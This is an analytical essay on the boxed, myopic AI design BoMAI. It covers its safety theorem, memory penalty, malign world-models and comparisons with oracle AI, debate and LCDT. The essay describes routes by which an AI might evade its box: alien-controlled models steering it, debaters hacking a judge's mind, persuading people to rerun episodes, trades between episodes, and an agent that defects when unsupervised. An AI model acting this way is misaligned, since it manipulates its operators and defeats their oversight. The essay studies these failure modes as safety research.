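Under the safety theorem, BoMAI uses a benign world-model in every episode after some point. The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes, and it allows any finite number of malign episodes beforehand. One commenter explained that the aliens' model would lose weight each time it made BoMAI do something strange, so it would eventually stop causing trouble if nothing disastrous happened first. Someone asked in a follow-up comment for a guarantee covering every episode, or at least a limit on the total damage, but Cohen had neither.

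Christiano used the same reasoning to question the amnesia chamber. Suppose BoMAI tampers with its memory because $\nu^{\dagger}$ predicts a reward for doing so. The two world-models then disagree about something BoMAI observes, and $\nu^{\dagger}$ loses weight if it is wrong. This can happen only finitely many times, so the theorem would hold without any drug.

Cohen replied that he wanted the result to follow "from reasons that don't require dangerous behavior in the interim". The drug was supposed to eliminate $\nu^{\dagger}$ without BoMAI testing it. Christiano doubted that this worked, because many other things resembling memory could cause the same trouble, and he thought the theorem ruled them out only through trial and error. Cohen disagreed, saying that every part of the proof ensured benign predictions about untried actions without testing them.

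Cohen's aim makes sense, since a proof that relies on learning from catastrophes would be worthless in practice. But he acknowledged that even if the human mentor controlled enough of the early episodes for BoMAI to be benign when it first took over, its world-model could then be inaccurate and possibly malign for a time. He could not think of a plausible dangerous model for that period, but said this was weak evidence because he had overlooked $\nu^{\dagger}$ for so long.

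In their 2021 article, Cohen and colleagues still offer only what they call "hand-waving" about the time before the limit. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could teach it this deliberately. This is a good reason not to expect BoMAI itself to start plotting early, but it is a much weaker answer to the problem of Dai's aliens, who could correctly predict the effect of the door and still betray BoMAI later.

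### From computation time to memory

The revision of 30 May 2019 dealt with the lookup table but kept the amnesia chamber. It measured simplicity by the number of internal states in the machine that ran the world-model, instead of by the length of the shortest program that could describe it. Building a table into the machine would add states, and calculating the table while running would use up the machine's computation budget, apart from a fixed one-off allowance.

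The version published at AAAI in 2020 replaced the speed prior with a penalty on memory. The penalty is still $\beta^{\ell}$, but $\ell$ is now the number of memory cells a world-model can use during an episode. Between episodes, the world-model can use unlimited memory. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues described the world-model as a machine with two work tapes, one of length $\ell$ and one of unlimited length. The machine cannot move along the unlimited tape during an episode. Between episodes it can use that tape, but it cannot output observations or rewards.

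This arrangement matches the sealed room because nothing BoMAI does in an episode can affect the outside world until the door opens. An accurate world-model can therefore leave the outside world frozen and update it afterwards. But $\nu^{\dagger}$ has to compute what happens outside before it outputs a reward, so it must represent those events on the limited tape. The design no longer needs a drug to make $\nu^{\dagger}$ waste time.

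The 2020 version left open how the prior depended on the machine itself. The 2021 article defines a world-model's space as $\ell + \log_2 S$, where $S$ is the machine's number of states, because doubling the states is equivalent to adding one cell. Its weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states.

The simpler the malign model is relative to the benign one, the harsher the penalty must be. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weight also halves with every bit in its description (Cohen and colleagues use a different rule). A malign model needs 20 more cells than a benign one, but its description is 30 bits shorter. At $\beta = 1/2$, the extra cells multiply its weight by $2^{-20}$ and the shorter description multiplies it by $2^{30}$, so it starts with 1,024 times the weight of the benign model. At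 $\beta = 1/4$, the extra cells multiply its weight by $2^{-40}$, so the benign model starts with 1,024 times the weight of the malign one.

The safety proof needs malign models to use more memory in the first place. This is the Space Requirements Assumption. It says that, with probability 1, every world-model that is not benign but predicts the results of BoMAI's actual policy closely enough from some episode onwards uses more space than the true world-model. From this, Cohen and colleagues prove that

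$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i > i_0:\ \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1.$$

BoMAI's MAP model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires. The probability that it also ends up using no more space than the truth approaches 1 as $\beta$ gets smaller. An accurate model that was not benign would need more space, so a model that meets both conditions must be benign.

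The limit makes this guarantee weaker in one respect than the May 2019 theorem, which gave eventual benignity with probability 1 for every $\beta$ below some threshold. The newer theorem leaves some chance of permanent failure at any particular $\beta$. To make that chance small, designers would have to know how the true world-model's weight compares with the combined weight of all the larger ones, which nobody does. They could choose an extremely small $\beta$, but BoMAI would then need more evidence before it accepted even a useful model of the room.

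### Evidence from ten simulated tasks

To test the assumption, Cohen and colleagues examined whether larger environments needed more memory in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple tasks for reinforcement-learning programs. They measured an environment's size by the number of dimensions in its state, such as positions and speeds, and memory by the width of a neural network's widest hidden layer. For each of ten tasks, they used the smallest network among the public leaderboard's agents that performed above the median.

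| Task | State dimensions | Network width |
|---|---:|---:|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width generally rises with size, but the two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of dimensions and differ fourfold in width. Difficulty and the programmers' choices matter too. Several of the agents used methods that learn which actions to take without predicting the environment, so their networks were not world-models.

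Cohen and colleagues say that the data do not settle the matter and that they mainly wanted to show the assumption is testable. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no existing data of that kind. The results make the general idea a little more plausible, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a malign model of a room needs more memory than a benign one.

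### Aliens under the memory penalty

The memory penalty works well against $\nu^{\dagger}$, which has to track outside events during the episode. Dai's aliens are harder to exclude because they could do their thinking between episodes, when memory is unlimited, and leave only a compact predictor of the room on the limited tape. The new prior also does not penalise computation time, so Cohen's argument that simulated life is slow no longer helps to exclude them.

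The assumption still covers some aliens, because it applies to every accurate world-model that is not benign. For example, aliens might correctly predict everything BoMAI observes but give false rewards for actions it never tries, to steer it towards the actions they want. Their model has to fit both the predictor and the rules for lying into the limited memory, which might take a few more cells than honest prediction. But they might save those cells by finding a better approximation of the room. The assumption is that they can't save enough, and neither the intuition about modelling a larger world nor the Gym data supports that.

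Aliens who betray BoMAI openly do not meet the assumption's standard of accuracy, because their predictions eventually fail. The theorem excludes them only in the long run, so they could still control BoMAI for a finite number of episodes, and a single episode would be enough in Dai's scenario.

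## 2019 to 2026: BoMAI beside oracle AI, debate and other myopic designs

Earlier proposals for boxing an AI left it a way out through the person who talked to it. Rohin Shah called this "an obvious glaring hole in the box" when he summarised BoMAI in the Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of AI safety research, in April 2019. He found it very interesting that Cohen had put the operator inside the box. During an episode, the only information that escapes is that the operator has not yet ended it. Shah was more doubtful about the proof. He was sceptical of anyone's intuitions about what programs can do with extreme amounts of computation, and he noted that the theorem allows arbitrarily bad behaviour early on.

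The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of the field from January 2020, mentioned BoMAI at the end of its technical part because it "didn't fit in any of the sections". The survey had sections on oracles, debate and decision theory, and BoMAI has something in common with each.

### When an oracle gets its reward

An oracle AI is a proposed AI that can only answer questions. An obvious way to build one is to reward it for accurate predictions, but someone then has to wait for events to show whether a prediction was right, and people may act on the prediction in the meantime. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* warns that a system maximising accuracy will end up choosing self-fulfilling predictions, which can be arbitrarily bad.

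Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of surviving the year if the oracle predicts survival, but is certain to fail if the oracle predicts failure, because that prediction would start a run. The oracle predicts failure because that prediction is certain to be right, while a prediction of survival would be right only 90% of the time.

BoMAI avoids this because the operator gives the reward before anyone outside can act on the answer. The drawback is that nobody can check the answer against later events before rewarding it. Cohen had originally tried to keep that check. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he described an earlier oracle that defined a true answer as one that helps a person make an accurate prediction:

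1. The operator asks a question and reads the oracle's answer.
2. The operator then receives a randomly drawn prediction task, such as whether a certain chemical change will suppress a certain molecule's activity, and has to make a prediction before leaving the room.
3. Later, people score the prediction against what actually happened, and the oracle receives a reward based on the score.

This reward depends on the outside world after the door has opened, so the oracle could gain from influencing that world despite the sealed room. Cohen instead relied on restricting the oracle's hypotheses. Each of its models for scoring predictions had to produce the correct result of the task without access to the oracle's answer. The oracle could consider how its answer would change the operator's prediction, but it could not represent the answer changing the facts. In the bank example, it would have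 no hypothesis in which its own forecast caused the run.

Experience could not correct this blind spot, since the oracle would have no better hypothesis to switch to. But if people did act on its answers, none of its hypotheses would describe the true world, and BoMAI's theorems assume that one does. The survey mentions another remedy, which uses randomisation to have the oracle predict what would happen if its predictions influenced nothing. For example, its owners could hide some answers at random and score only those. That would be hard to combine with Cohen's scheme, where the operator has to read an answer before it can be rewarded.

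Cohen also saw that the scoring rule mattered. If the oracle were scored on the share of correct predictions, it would tell the operator to predict that every treatment will fail, because most do. If 2% of treatments work, always predicting failure is right 98% of the time. Advice that lets the operator recognise 80% of the successes and 95% of the failures is more useful, but it leads to correct predictions only 94.7% of the time. If successes and failures had equal weight, the useless advice would score 50% and the useful advice 87.5%. Cohen did not specify a better rule, but he expected one to produce accurate information that a person could understand.

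Cohen later noticed that "oracle" was the wrong word. If the operator asked how to cure cancer, the system might reply that the question didn't matter and teach them some economics instead, because that would improve more of their predictions. Choosing tasks related to the question would make a relevant answer more likely. Cohen had left the scheme out of the paper after realising that the same room would work for an ordinary reinforcement learner, and he didn't express much confidence in it.

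### Answers that only look good

Without the later check, BoMAI has to satisfy the operator immediately. Christiano won $20 for pointing out that this produces "answers that look good to a human" rather than "actually good answers". He considered this the main problem with BoMAI's competitiveness. He expected anyone relying on BoMAI to "quickly be left behind" if other people had less restricted AI advisers.

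Another commenter gave the example of advice to build wind farms, which might kill birds and let pests multiply. An AI that kept running could adjust its advice, but BoMAI's episode would already be over. The operator could report the problem in a later episode, but could not take back the reward for the bad advice.

Christiano also criticised the exhaustive planning search as uncompetitive. He estimated that it would evaluate the world-model about $2^{m}$ times for an episode of $m$ steps, or about $10^{15}$ times for $m = 50$, and each evaluation might involve simulating a person. Cohen suggested replacing it with something like Monte Carlo tree search, which samples only some of the possible sequences. He thought that if such a change broke the safety result, the most plausible reason would be that it gave malign optimisers another way in. Christiano would have preferred to state what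 a realistic planner can do and prove something about an algorithm that uses such a planner.

He also argued that anyone who analyses an algorithm's safety in the limit should analyse its competitiveness there too. If an algorithm becomes safe only once it is impractical, its behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to any version people could run. Cohen agreed, but did not think that BoMAI became safe only at that point.

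Cohen relied on evaluators learning from one episode to the next to deal with answers that were merely plausible. If BoMAI's proposal failed the cancer researcher's test, the researcher would learn from the failure and be harder to convince next time, and Cohen thought a correct proposal would probably appear eventually. He also said he would ask BoMAI how to make a safe AGI without its restrictions, then use the next episode to ask why that design would fail.

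Dai replied that the criticism would be just as optimised to sound good as the original answer. The operator would need another episode to rebut the criticism, then another to challenge that rebuttal, and would have to start again whenever an answer turned out to be bad. The operator would in effect be searching an exponentially large tree of arguments by hand. If every claim has three plausible rebuttals and an argument is ten exchanges deep, the tree has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ endings.

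Cohen accepted that the search was exponential, but he expected the operator to get better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, until correct arguments became a good way for BoMAI to sound convincing. Dai thought the process might equally take the operator through all the bad arguments that people find persuasive. He did not know how to find out which would happen without a superintelligent AI to test.

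Cohen's reply is stronger for cancer research than for AGI safety. A laboratory result can rule out a bad treatment however well BoMAI argued for it, so the researcher doesn't have to explore the whole tree. There is no comparably safe way to test a design for an unrestricted AGI, so the operator would have to judge it mostly by argument.

### Debate in a sealed room

Researchers had proposed AI safety via debate to automate this kind of search. Two AIs argue before a human judge, and each tries to win. As the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* explains, the debaters follow the most contested line of argument, so the judge checks only one path through the tree. In the example above, the judge would check ten exchanges instead of tens of thousands of endings. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

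Dai asked whether debate was also "benign" in Cohen's sense. Cohen answered "No!" Either debater could benefit from getting the operator to create another AI that would take over the world, replace the operator and settle the debate in that debater's favour. Competition between the debaters does not remove this incentive.

Dai suggested enclosing the debaters and the judge in a box with a door that ended the episode when it opened. Cohen thought this would be nearly the same as BoMAI if it also had the amnesia chamber and the human explorer. Without the chamber, he thought the system might still be benign but did not know how to prove it. Without the explorer, he doubted that anyone could strongly guarantee its usefulness. The published BoMAI replaced the chamber with a memory penalty, so a boxed debate would presumably need that penalty too.

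Cohen had also considered running two copies of BoMAI, with the second receiving one minus the first's reward. Dai objected that each copy would have to simulate the other, which is impossible. Cohen withdrew the idea and suggested that each copy instead plan for the most damaging reply its opponent might make, as a chess program does. Dai thought that should work, but found it hard to predict what superintelligent debaters would do to a human judge.

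A debater about to lose could claim that its opponent was hacking the judge's mind and tell the judge to stop reading. Because the claim might be true, the judge could not safely ask the opponent for a defence. Cohen suggested that the judge stop reading and give the accuser a 25% chance of victory. Dai noticed that this would reward real attacks. If honest debaters each win half the time, a debater who attacks the judge and provokes an accusation wins 75% of the time. Both sides might then race to attack first.

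Cohen answered that the judge could usually require the accuser to expose the manipulation in words. This works only if words can undo the attack. Dai compared the risk to a buffer overflow, a software flaw that can let an attacker take over a computer. If the human mind had a similar flaw, warnings would be useless while the judge kept reading. Dai found no argument against this possibility in the original debate paper, and Cohen had little to add. The sealed room would remove a debater's reason to seek power outside but would not protect the judge.

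### Trades between episodes and extra copies

The room also does not stop one episode from influencing the next through a returning operator. Suppose BoMAI could give up one point of reward to leave the operator in a generous mood, which would earn the next episode three extra points. If BoMAI did this in every episode, each would come out two points ahead.

As a causal decision theorist, BoMAI would not make the sacrifice. By the time episode 117 begins, BoMAI has already either made the sacrifice in episode 116 or not. If it helped episode 118, it would lose a point in episode 117 and get nothing in return. An agent that thought its choice determined what it did in all its other episodes might cooperate, which is the kind of trade cousin_it feared.

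A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* worried that causal decision theory was unstable, and that BoMAI might therefore create a different kind of agent to serve its goals. Another participant replied that the operator would have to leave the room to build such an agent. BoMAI might instead create one inside the operator's mind, but with that much control it could make the operator give it the maximum reward. Cohen agreed and tentatively added that a causal decision theorist has no reason to change itself if its policy affects the world only through the actions it takes. That condition would fail if someone else could simulate BoMAI and respond to its policy in advance, but BoMAI plans as if the condition always holds.

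The worry about extra copies, which does not involve trade, is that BoMAI might raise its expected reward by getting people to rerun an episode. Suppose the original run of episode 117 is heading for a reward of 2 out of 10, and BoMAI produces text that leads people to run the episode another 99 times, with each copy receiving 10. If BoMAI could not tell which run it was in, its expected reward would rise to 9.92. Cohen first answered that episode 117 occurs only once in every world-model, as a particular stretch of input and output. The commenter replied that an agent could care only about its current run and still want the copies, because they would make its current run more likely to be one that received 10.

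Cohen conceded this version and left it to the prior, as with the memory cell. He also pointed out that experience would rule out such a world-model if two copies ever received different observations or rewards. However, that evidence would arrive only after BoMAI had caused people to make copies. The published memory penalty should help here for the same reason it helps against the memory-cell model.

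These answers apply to BoMAI as written, which calculates its plan from an explicit formula. A practical system that learned its behaviour through training might differ. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a later forum post, cites a finding by Krueger and colleagues that rewarding only short-term results and giving the future no weight does not fully remove the incentive for non-myopic behaviour. The generous-operator example suggests one way this could happen. A policy that always passes the favour on earns two more points per episode than one that never does. If training selects policies by their average score over many episodes, it could favour the generous policy even though no episode gains from its own sacrifice.

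### A myopia about other agents

The same post proposes a different kind of myopia, Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT), which it traces to earlier work on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) rather than to BoMAI. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory considers all the effects of its action. An LCDT agent cuts the last link in every causal path from its decision to another agent's decision or to its own future decisions. It replaces each of those decisions with a fixed expectation, so it chooses as if nobody will respond to what it does. It makes the cuts only while choosing, so it can still learn how people respond.

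*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* tests this on a simple model of deception. An agent goes through some steps where an overseer checks its action, then others where nobody does, and it cannot tell which kind of step it is at. Defecting ends the run and scores 1 point with an overseer or 4 without one. Cooperating moves the agent to the next step, and cooperating to the end scores nothing. With one step of each kind, an agent that sets its odds in advance does best by cooperating with probability 3/8, which averages about 1.56 points, compared with 1 for always defecting. An LCDT agent ignores the overseer's response, so only the unsupervised case affects its choice, and it always defects. The designers want this because they can catch the behaviour during training.

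In Cohen's room, an LCDT agent would have no reason to manipulate the operator or to help. Its text affects the reward only through the operator's decisions, so every answer would seem equally good to it. The post acknowledges that such an agent could not even ask a person to open a door. It proposes using LCDT agents mainly as simulators, for example to imitate HCH, an imagined tree of people who answer a question by delegating parts of it to others. Christiano had mentioned HCH in the BoMAI thread when he suggested simulating a person who could think for a long time. Cohen, however, thought plain imitation learning was not competitive, and he suspected that malign optimisers were about as likely to appear in an imitator as in a world-model.

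The post also criticises myopia based on a time limit, because nobody knows how to choose the limit. If it is too short, the AI may be useless, and if it is too long, the AI may be deceptive. For BoMAI, this criticism applies mainly to the operator, because a longer episode gives BoMAI more time to influence the operator, who is in the room, but still ends before outside events can affect BoMAI's reward.

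LCDT requires the agent's model to label other agents correctly. If the model represents a person as a collection of mechanical parts, none of them marked as an agent, LCDT has no link to cut and the agent may deceive that person. BoMAI needs no such labels, because a sealed room blocks influence on the outside world, whether through people or machines.
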